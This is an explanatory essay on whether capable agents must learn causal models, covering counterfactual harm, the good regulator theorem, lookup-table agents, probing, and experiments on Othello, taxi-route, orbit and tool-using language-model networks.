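Some statisticians reject goals of this kind. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Treating everyone produces the most recoveries, so any rule that leads to a different decision results in fewer. Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, unless the world is fully deterministic.

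On this view, harm needs a different definition. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) describe an "interventionist" definition: a treatment is harmful if it lowers a patient's expected utility, given what is known about the patient. Level 2 knowledge is enough to apply this definition. But it treats the two drugs with 80% survival as equally good, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that never kills.

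Another criticism is that counterfactual goals are irrational. Suppose someone must play Russian roulette with either a one in six or a one in seven chance of death, and the two outcomes are independent. In 1/7 of cases, the first option would kill them and the second would not. In 5/42 of cases, the second would kill them and the first would not. An agent that gives deaths caused by choosing the second option twice the weight of lives saved by choosing it would choose the first, which is absurd because the first is more likely to kill them.

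In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that the same weights can be reasonable elsewhere. They replace death with rearrest before trial, and the two options with release and cash bail, respectively. Bail then prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes, but a judge might still release people because harm caused by the state seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. They also prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the options are described by what would have happened as well as what does happen. Ignoring counterfactual outcomes requires an additional axiom, which a rational agent can reject. This proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the objection that harm aversion can lead to more deaths.

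Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a related problem with three options for treating tuberculosis. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. These comparisons rank the options in a circle because the default changes from one comparison to the next. With a single fixed default, as in the formula above, each option gets one score, so the ranking can't be circular.

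A goal can also refer to counterfactual outcomes without requiring level 3 knowledge. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves that level 2 knowledge is always enough to evaluate such a goal if and only if the goal is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one action. An example is a doctor's score that adds 1 if the patient survives and subtracts ½ if the patient would have survived under the other treatment. Harm is not such a sum, because it depends on the combination of surviving without treatment and dying with it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar test and places a quantity at level 3 if it depends on the joint distribution of a person's possible outcomes.

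Even a harm-averse agent may not need to know the exact amount of harm. In Dawid and Senn's example, treatment raises recovery by 28 percentage points and harms at most 21% of patients. Treating is therefore best whatever the true harm is, provided the weight on harm, λ, is below 0.28/0.21, or about 1.33. In the two models with 50% survival, where pain relief worth 0.1 is the only average benefit, the best choice depends on the unknown harm once λ exceeds 0.2.

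## Whether the agent has the model its behaviour reveals

The recovery theorems prove that an observer can compute a model of the environment from a capable agent's policy, but not that the agent stores a model or uses one to work anything out. The good regulator theorem, mentioned earlier, doesn't prove this either.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system it regulates, meaning the two have the same structure. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

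In their setting, a system is in some state S, a regulator chooses an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes Z as predictable as possible, as measured by low entropy. The proof has two steps:

1. An optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If it produced two, it could make Z more predictable by always choosing whichever of them is more common overall.
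2. If several actions lead to that outcome, alternating between them is needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same state.

The action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that only passed on the state it receives would still qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Predictable outcomes needn't be good ones either, since a stuck heater that keeps a greenhouse at a steady 60°C is a perfect regulator by this standard.

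According to Wentworth, the theorem shows only that every simplest optimal regulator behaves the same as one that first works out the state and then chooses its action.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, suppose a mechanic inspects a machine in the evening and leaves a note. In the morning, a colleague who hasn't seen the machine reads the note, learns the price of a new part and decides whether to replace the old one. Replacing the part is worth 1 if it is faulty and 0 otherwise, so the colleague should replace it if the probability of a fault is higher than the price.

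If the price is always 0.5, the note can be one word. If the price can be anything from 0 to 1, the note has to convey the exact probability, because even 0.64 and 0.66 call for different decisions when the price is 0.65. If there is also a reason to keep the note short, it will leave out everything else, such as whether the mechanic heard a rattle or smelled smoke.

Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that makes optimal decisions, receives information in two batches, and stores as little of the first as possible. The second batch determines which problem the regulator faces, and the possible problems must be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system's state call for different decisions in at least one of them. The stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch, though the regulator may encode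 them in any way.

This conclusion is about what is inside the regulator, but it depends heavily on storage being limited. With unlimited storage, the mechanic could leave a video of the whole inspection and let the colleague do all the reasoning. The stored probabilities are also at level 1, unless the "state" includes causal facts, such as which of two variables causes the other.

Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal good regulator theorem. It covers imperfect agents, and the model it recovers predicts the effects of interventions. A constant policy can't pass as a model, because it would have high regret after some interventions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* likewise requires a range of tests on which an agent that always gives the same answer does badly. But the newer recovery theorems still start from behaviour, so they can't distinguish an agent that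 reasons with a model from one that behaves as if it did.

### A lookup table that passes every test

In the worked example for announced changes, X causes Y, and the agent earns 1 if its decision D matches Y. As an extreme case, suppose the agent is just a list that gives the best decision for each announcement. One row might pair the announcement "X will be set to 0 with probability 0.6, and otherwise Y will be set to 1" with the decision D = 1.

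A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or swap its values. Two variables therefore have 16 combinations. A list of these combinations and every mixture of two of them, in steps of one percentage point, has 11,896 rows.

An observer can recover the causal network from this list almost exactly. In the rows that mix setting X to 0 with setting Y to 1, the best decision changes between q = 0.71 and q = 0.72. This places P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) between 0.694 and 0.704, and the true value is 0.7. Apart from rounding, the list and the network contain the same information. Yet the agent only finds a row and carries out its decision, without calculating a probability.

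The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose the agent may now take a sure payoff of 0.65 instead of choosing D. An agent that can calculate with the network, told that X will be 0, would work out that D = 0 earns 0.7 and turn down the sure payoff. The list has no row for this choice, and although it contains the necessary information, somebody would have to run the observer's procedure to extract it. So an encoded model can explain how narrow training leads to general competence only if the agent can use it.

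The papers that prove these theorems claim less than their titles may suggest. Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent plans with the model, and they say that they can't make deeper claims about what an agent knows. When Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent has "learned" a causal model, they mean that its policy determines the answer to every question the model could answer. The list meets this definition.

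### Where the table could come from

The best reply to the lookup-table objection is that someone or something has to fill in the table. A learning algorithm computes a policy from its training data, and an observer can compute the causal network from that policy, so the data must already determine the network. Building agents without explicit models therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of finding out what causes what.

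This reply is good as a point about the data, but it doesn't apply to what the learner does with them. A learner could try both decisions 100 times after each announcement and write down the better one. After about 2.4 million trials, its records would be more than enough to determine the network, even though it had never compared two rows. A learner that already knew X causes Y without confounding would need to estimate only three probabilities. With 100 relevant trials for each, the typical error would be at most five percentage points.

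An agent that copes with announcements it never met in training can't have filled in those rows by trial and error. A bare list would also be impractically long, since 20 yes-or-no variables allow about a trillion combinations of local interventions, even without mixtures. A causal network over the same variables needs at most 160 probabilities if no variable has more than three parents. Any real agent that is robust in a large environment must therefore use something far more compact than a list, though it might be something other than a causal network, such as a set of rules that gives nearly the same decisions.

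Behaviour can also show that an agent's internal states differ between situations, as in the results about memory at forks and about hidden facts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more distinctions than the tests require, then their memory states correspond one to one. This theorem specifies which histories the agents must tell apart, but not how they compute their decisions.

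### Looking inside the agent

Researchers with access to a neural network can also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. One method uses a probe, a small additional model trained on the activations to predict a fact about the environment, such as the position of a piece on a board.

Richens and colleagues compare probing with recovering the model from behaviour. Their procedure needs only the policy, so it works even if a company keeps a network's weights private. The same algorithm also works for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, whereas a probe must be fitted to a particular network and may need retraining when the network or environment changes. Researchers usually train the probe with the right answers, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Probes also typically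 find a description of the present state, while the recovery procedure finds how the state will change.

If an agent has an accurate model but often makes planning mistakes, its regret may be so high that its behaviour reveals little about the model. A probe could still find the model. But a probe could miss a model that an observer can recover from behaviour. When the lookup-table agent processes an announcement, only one row needs to be active, so no single internal state contains the network.

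A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To test this, researchers edit the activations that represent a state and check whether the agent acts as if the state had changed. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained on the board game Othello.

Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of test to show that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". The test requires the agent to change its behaviour appropriately after interventions. They argue that this assumes low regret under interventions, which by the 2024 theorem amounts to assuming a causal model from the start.

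The charge is fair against anyone who assumes such consistency to prove that the agent has a model. It is weaker against the experiment, because the researcher tests whether the edit changes the agent's behaviour in the right way, and the agent could fail. The experiments also cover far fewer changes than the 2024 theorem requires, so passing them doesn't imply that the agent has a complete causal network.

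A more serious limitation is that an agent can pass this test with only level 1 knowledge. Suppose a weather model has learned that a low barometer reading precedes storms. If a researcher edits its activations to represent a low reading, it will forecast a storm. This shows that the representation affects the forecast, but not that the model can distinguish a reading that fell naturally from one that somebody lowered by tampering with the barometer.

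Editing a mechanism would be more informative than editing a state. Suppose an agent stores the network from the worked example, and a researcher changes the stored value of P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) from 0.7 to 0.9. The agent's switching point for mixtures of setting X to 0 and setting Y to 1 should move from 5/7 to 5/9. Its switching point when someone may set Y to 0, and nothing else changes, should move from 5/6 to 1. To make the same changes in the lookup table, the researcher would have to rewrite 16 rows for each of these two kinds of announcement, and others too. If one edit changes every decision that depends on a mechanism and no others, this is good evidence that the agent computes with a representation of that mechanism.

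### True dynamics and the agent's beliefs

The recovered model could describe either the environment or the agent's beliefs about it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem showing that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the person acts as if maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities. Those probabilities represent the person's beliefs and may be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that one might assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, although acting at random requires no knowledge of the environment.

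The procedure in their own theorem recovers the true transition probabilities because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. They also describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. This variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one. But it assumes much less than Savage's theorem, which requires strict rationality and a ranking of all possible acts.

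The sticky door opens 30% of the time, so a competent robot facing ten tries switches from choosing "more than k openings" to choosing "at most k" at k = 3. Suppose a robot switches at k = 5 instead. An observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude that the door opens half the time, while one who assumes only that it acts consistently on its beliefs will conclude that the robot believes this. Deciding between these conclusions requires independent evidence of the robot's success, because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

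The observer also has to know the agent's goal. In the worked example, a switch at q = 5/7 implies a probability of 0.7 if both kinds of match are worth 1 to the agent, but 0.84 if matching Y = 1 is worth 1.5.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, give the observer an even larger role. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model inside, but they prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This is compatible with the lookup-table objection, since this interpretation doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the agent.

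### Interventions as ordinary variables

So far, a "causal" model has meant one that answers level 2 questions. But some researchers doubt that these questions are fundamentally different from level 1 questions. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) explains how the statistician Philip Dawid adds a "regime indicator" to the variables. The indicator F for a variable X is "idle" if nobody interferes with X, and otherwise equals the value somebody sets X to.

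In the example where X and Y agree 80% of the time, the two possible causal directions now correspond to different conditional probabilities:

| | P(Y=1), given X=1 and F idle | P(Y=1), given F=1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The level 2 quantity P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is now the ordinary conditional probability P(Y=1 | F=1). If X causes Y without confounding, then Y is conditionally independent of F given X, meaning that once we know X, knowing F doesn't help us predict Y. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) similarly treats the do-notation as shorthand, and equates P(y | do(x)) with the probability of y given x in a randomised trial.

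Dawid doesn't assign probabilities to the regimes, since F represents a choice, but most of the usual rules for conditional independence still apply. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) found that one step in his development, which treats several indicators as independent, isn't valid in general. His conclusions still hold because of the special structure of these indicators.

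Mohseni (2025), a talk titled *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, challenges the claim of Bareinboim and colleagues to have proved that causal statements can't be reduced to probabilistic ones. It announced a general reduction of statements about interventions, within the same structural causal models. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a paper by Daniel Herrmann, Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing, forthcoming in 2026, reduces reasoning about interventions to probabilistic reasoning over a larger set of variables.

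The reduction and the causal hierarchy theorem seem compatible, because they concern different sets of variables. Applied to the larger set, the theorem means that data in which F is always idle don't determine the probabilities for F = 0 and F = 1. A learner still needs experiments or causal assumptions to find them.

The reduction does change how we classify an agent's knowledge. In the casino example, we saw that level 3 knowledge can become level 2 if we treat an intention and an action as separate variables. In the same way, level 2 knowledge becomes level 1 if we treat interventions as variables. The agents in the 2024 theorem receive each announced change as an input, so we can describe everything they need to know as conditional probabilities given that input. A system trained only to predict can learn these probabilities if its data record who set what.

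But the agent needs as much information as before. For X and Y, with an indicator for each, the larger set has seven separate probabilities: three for when nobody intervenes, and one for each way of setting a single variable. If X causes Y without confounding, three of these determine the rest. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of regimes, but the 160 probabilities in the sparse network above would be enough for all of them. Even if we could in principle do without causal language, the network is still a very efficient summary.

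The reduction also doesn't explain what counts as an intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) emphasises that someone has to decide which real actions correspond to which interventions in a model. For example, a doctor can lower a patient's blood pressure with a drug or with exercise. If exercise also protects the heart in other ways, it isn't an intervention on blood pressure alone, and recognising this requires causal knowledge. In the online discussion *what is the interpretation of the do operator*, one contributor argues that theories like Pearl's therefore don't reduce causation to something non-causal. They explain causal relations between variables partly by the causal relations between those variables and interventions, which the contributor considers informative and not circular.

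The same method doesn't eliminate level 3, because no regime lets anyone observe a patient's outcomes both with and without treatment.

The reduction also brings back the question of how an agent stores what it knows. It could have a separate entry for every regime, like the lookup table, or a few mechanisms from which it computes the entries. The two would differ in a regime the agent has never met. If the agent has seen people set X and set Z, but never both at once, it can predict the result of setting both by combining separate mechanisms, as Madapathi's causal model did for pairs of actions, but not from a list that has no entry for that case.

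## What trained networks have learned about cause and effect

Researchers have trained networks on small worlds with known rules and compared what they learned with what they can do, to find out whether the networks store mechanisms or something more like a lookup table.

### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation, because a single move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. The network was trained only on the move lists of 20 million random games, without the boards or the rules, yet it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

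A probe could determine from the network's activations whether a square on the Othello board was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello had also learned the board's layout.

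The choice of training games made a large difference. A second network, trained on championship games, predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the two networks' moves with other legal ones in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

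This is roughly what the theory predicts. Predicting well on games like those in training requires only level 1 knowledge, which may not help after an unusual move. A network that has to predict legal moves after almost any sequence must distinguish sequences that allow different continuations. It doesn't strictly have to store the board, because its input at every step includes all the moves so far, and it could compute what it needs from them each time. The experiment didn't change the rules of Othello, so it didn't test adaptation to a domain shift.

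### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes and found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, only 8% of its rides were valid. For a network trained on random walks through the city, all rides were valid with 10% of turns replaced, and 74% were valid with 75% replaced.

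Even so, a map reconstructed from the second network's rides contained streets that ran in impossible directions. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. To test whether the network used the map, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but required different turns to reach it. While the taxi was at one intersection, they edited the network's activations to represent the other. The network then chose the correct turn for the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead.

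They also tested whether the network had learned how intersections are connected. When they inserted the representation of an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection increased the most for 77% of streets. This is evidence that the network had learned how the taxi's position changes, as well as how to represent its current position.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's illegal turns to interference between its representations of more than 4,500 intersections, which are packed closely together. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak, and the network may take a turn that is legal only at some other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those on the rides used to reconstruct the map. When the researchers strengthened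 the signal for the correct position, the success rate in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The weak position signal therefore explains some of the network's failures, but perhaps not all.

They applied the same measurements to other networks. In the detour test, the network had to take the legal turn it considered least likely at about three quarters of steps:

| Training data | Intersections identified reliably | Street connections recovered | Success after detours |
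|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

The two networks with poor maps almost always failed. Of the two with good maps, the smaller was more successful, apparently because it lost track of its position less often. So a good map didn't guarantee good navigation. This is consistent with the sufficiency theorems, which don't guarantee that a network with an accurate model will use it well.

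Of the proofs that causal knowledge is necessary, the one about multi-step goals applies here. A street map is a deterministic transition kernel, and the policy of an agent that is competent at all multi-step goals determines such a kernel exactly. The network trained on shortest routes was competent only at getting from one place to another by a familiar kind of route, so it did not need a good map. A detour puts the taxi somewhere unusual but leaves the city unchanged, so it tests whether the network can reach goals, not whether it can adapt to a domain shift. Closing a street and giving the network that information would have been a domain shift.

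### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

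Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict forces. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a method called symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance.

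A simple comparison method estimated each force from the two known cases with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The regression on these estimates gave Newton's formula for all five samples.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because only the simple method received the masses directly. A light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so a record of its positions doesn't reveal the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the network's further training.

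The missing masses also can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. As another check, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can both be worked out from their movements. The regression again produced a wrong formula.

Force is only one quantity, and a network might organise its knowledge of orbits differently. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It works as follows:

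1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the true state of the world, such as a weighted sum of a planet's position and velocity.
2. Train a copy of the network on a few examples of this quantity, and record its predictions for new cases.
3. Repeat this with many invented quantities.
4. Check whether the copies usually make similar predictions for cases with similar states, and different predictions for cases with different states.

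The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones, which a network that relies on the true state should not do.

The probe gave poor results for Othello too. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should treat them alike. A network trained on Othello treated them alike no more reliably than an untrained one, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet after learning a new task, saying which player has more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. So the trained network had learned something reusable about the board, even though the probe barely detected it.

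Networks trained to predict the next step seem to first learn the distinctions that matter for that step. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. The taxi network also had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its input. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and learned this only roughly. The researchers trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead, adding noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors.

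What these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

| Positions the network can see | How well probes recover the force (R²) | How well probes recover the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long record, a network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it computes the force. It has little choice, because for short time steps Δt the next position is approximately

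r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that sees two positions and predicts the third accurately must therefore compute something equivalent to the acceleration. In these simulations the sun always had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, which made it easier to learn than in the original experiment.

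The networks with a long record made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Learning the force would therefore not have helped them in the task they were trained on. They are a clear example of networks that need only level 1 knowledge to be competent in an unchanged environment.

If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would fall inwards until it was a third of its former distance from the sun. A network that continued the old ellipse would get this wrong. To predict the new path from an announcement that the mass was about to double, a network would need to have learned how the sun's mass affects the planet's acceleration. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better in situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this, and neither study included an announced change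 in the sun's mass or in the law of gravity.

### Reciting and inferring

Language models are harder to assess because the text they learn from is full of statements about causes. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that such models may be "causal parrots". A model can correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because many people have written so. On this account, the model has level 1 knowledge of which statements tend to go together in text, and the level 2 knowledge about the atmosphere came from the people who wrote them. To infer the answer, the model would have to derive it from measurements or a description of the mechanism.

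A model that had stored the right answer to every possible question would resemble the lookup table. The difference between recalling an answer and inferring it matters when nobody has written the answer down, as when a factory has just installed a new machine. Tests meant to measure inference therefore use invented cases.

CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, has questions at all three levels. Each question describes a small causal graph in words, sometimes using made-up terms, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer that follows by formal calculation. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object that such questions often require knowledge of specialised techniques. If a model answers wrongly, it is hard to tell whether it misunderstood the graph, chose the wrong formula or made an arithmetic error.

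They use short computer programs instead. One program picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8 and receives an input x. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. We can ask a question at each level about this program:

- *Level 1.* A run with x = 10 returned −4. What was r? It was 6, because 6 − 10 = −4.
- *Level 2.* What will a new run return with x = 20? It will return 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160, with equal probability.
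- *Level 3.* A run with x = 10 returned −4. What would it have returned with x = 20? It would have returned 6 × 20 = 120.

The level 3 question requires abduction to find r. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that many supposedly counterfactual tests leave this step out. If a question states that r is 6 and asks for the result with x = 20, anyone who can run the program can answer it, even if the question is worded like a counterfactual.

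They compared questions that hid r with questions that revealed it. The models of 2025 were 25% to 40% less accurate when they had to infer r, and some simply assumed a value for it. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are now of historical interest. But the study also compared two ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programs with simple "if" conditions. The table gives the percentage of level 3 questions it answered exactly right:

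| Training | Programs like those in training | Several hidden numbers | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 59.0 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 67.8 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Imitation greatly improved the model's answers about familiar kinds of program but did not help with loops. Skills learned from rewards carried over better, though the model still got most questions about loops wrong, often because of calculation errors.

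Both CLadder and these programs supply a causal model in the question, so they measure whether a language model can reason with one. They don't measure whether it has learned one, which is what the recovery theorems are about.

### Agents whose tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the setting of those theorems by testing language-model agents after their environment had changed. The agents called programs, known as tools, to look up places and do calculations. The researchers trained one agent to imitate recorded solutions and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both learned to solve nearly all the tasks in the original environment.

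The agents were then tested with changed tools, and the changes were included in the tool descriptions. In one test, a tool that used to multiply a number by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1. The agent trained with rewards generally followed the new rule, but the one trained by imitation was more likely to keep using the old one. In another test, the agents needed the result of tool B to use tool A, instead of the other way around. Both agents became much less accurate and often acted as if the old order still applied.

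Training itself had caused some of this rigidity. After 800 steps of imitation, the reversal reduced the agent's accuracy by 28.0 percentage points. Without this training, the same model's accuracy fell by only 8.5 points, although it also started with lower accuracy. When Lv and colleagues included altered examples in the training data, the drop shrank to 9.8 points. Rewording the tools' names and descriptions alone reduced it to 10.6 points. The agent could then no longer rely on familiar names and presumably had to pay more attention to the descriptions.

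These failures differ from the ones in the theorems. In the theorems, an agent that has to respond to "X will be set to 0" must already know how X affects everything else. The descriptions here gave the agents the new rule or the new order, so they had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. Reversing the order of two tools also changes the causal structure, which goes beyond the local interventions the 2024 theorem covers.

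Training can also make agents worse in environments they have not seen. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model in one of four text-based environments: an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a household and a science laboratory. They tested it in the other three. In their first experiments, scores in the training environment rose while scores in the others fell.

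Training in environments with more information to process and longer, harder plans generally preserved more of the model's other abilities. Adding irrelevant details to the model's observations during training also helped, possibly because the model had to learn which information mattered. The resemblance between the training environment and the new one was not the main factor. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for the laboratory than training in the household did, even though the household's tasks with objects are similar to the laboratory's.

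The recovery theorems do not apply when an agent moves from a puzzle to a laboratory, because the new environment has different variables. An agent could have a perfect causal model of Sokoban and know nothing about chemistry. The decline in other abilities therefore results from training and does not show that the model lacked causal knowledge of its training environment.

Both of these 2026 studies used 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The studies provide evidence of how narrow training affects small models, but they can't establish how well the strongest current agents cope with changed rules.

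### Robustness without a causal model

None of these experiments has shown a network adapting to a wide range of changes without a causal model. Showing this would require researchers to test a network under such changes and also look inside it for a causal model, and each experiment did only one of the two. The researchers who looked for models of Othello, Manhattan and the solar system didn't change the rules, the streets or the law of gravity, and those who changed the agents' tools didn't look inside the agents.

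If someone reported a robust network whose behaviour revealed no causal model, one of the 2024 theorem's conditions must have failed, because the theorem itself is mathematically proven. For example, the tests might have included too few kinds of change, or the same decision might have been good enough after every change.

The theorem does allow a robust network with no causal model *inside* it, as the lookup table showed. To find one, researchers would first have to announce to the network many changes absent from its training, including new combinations, and confirm that it responded well to nearly all of them. They would then have to search its activations and weights for stored mechanisms and find none. Even then, they might have searched for the wrong variables, just as probes for force would have missed what the networks that fitted ellipses had learned.
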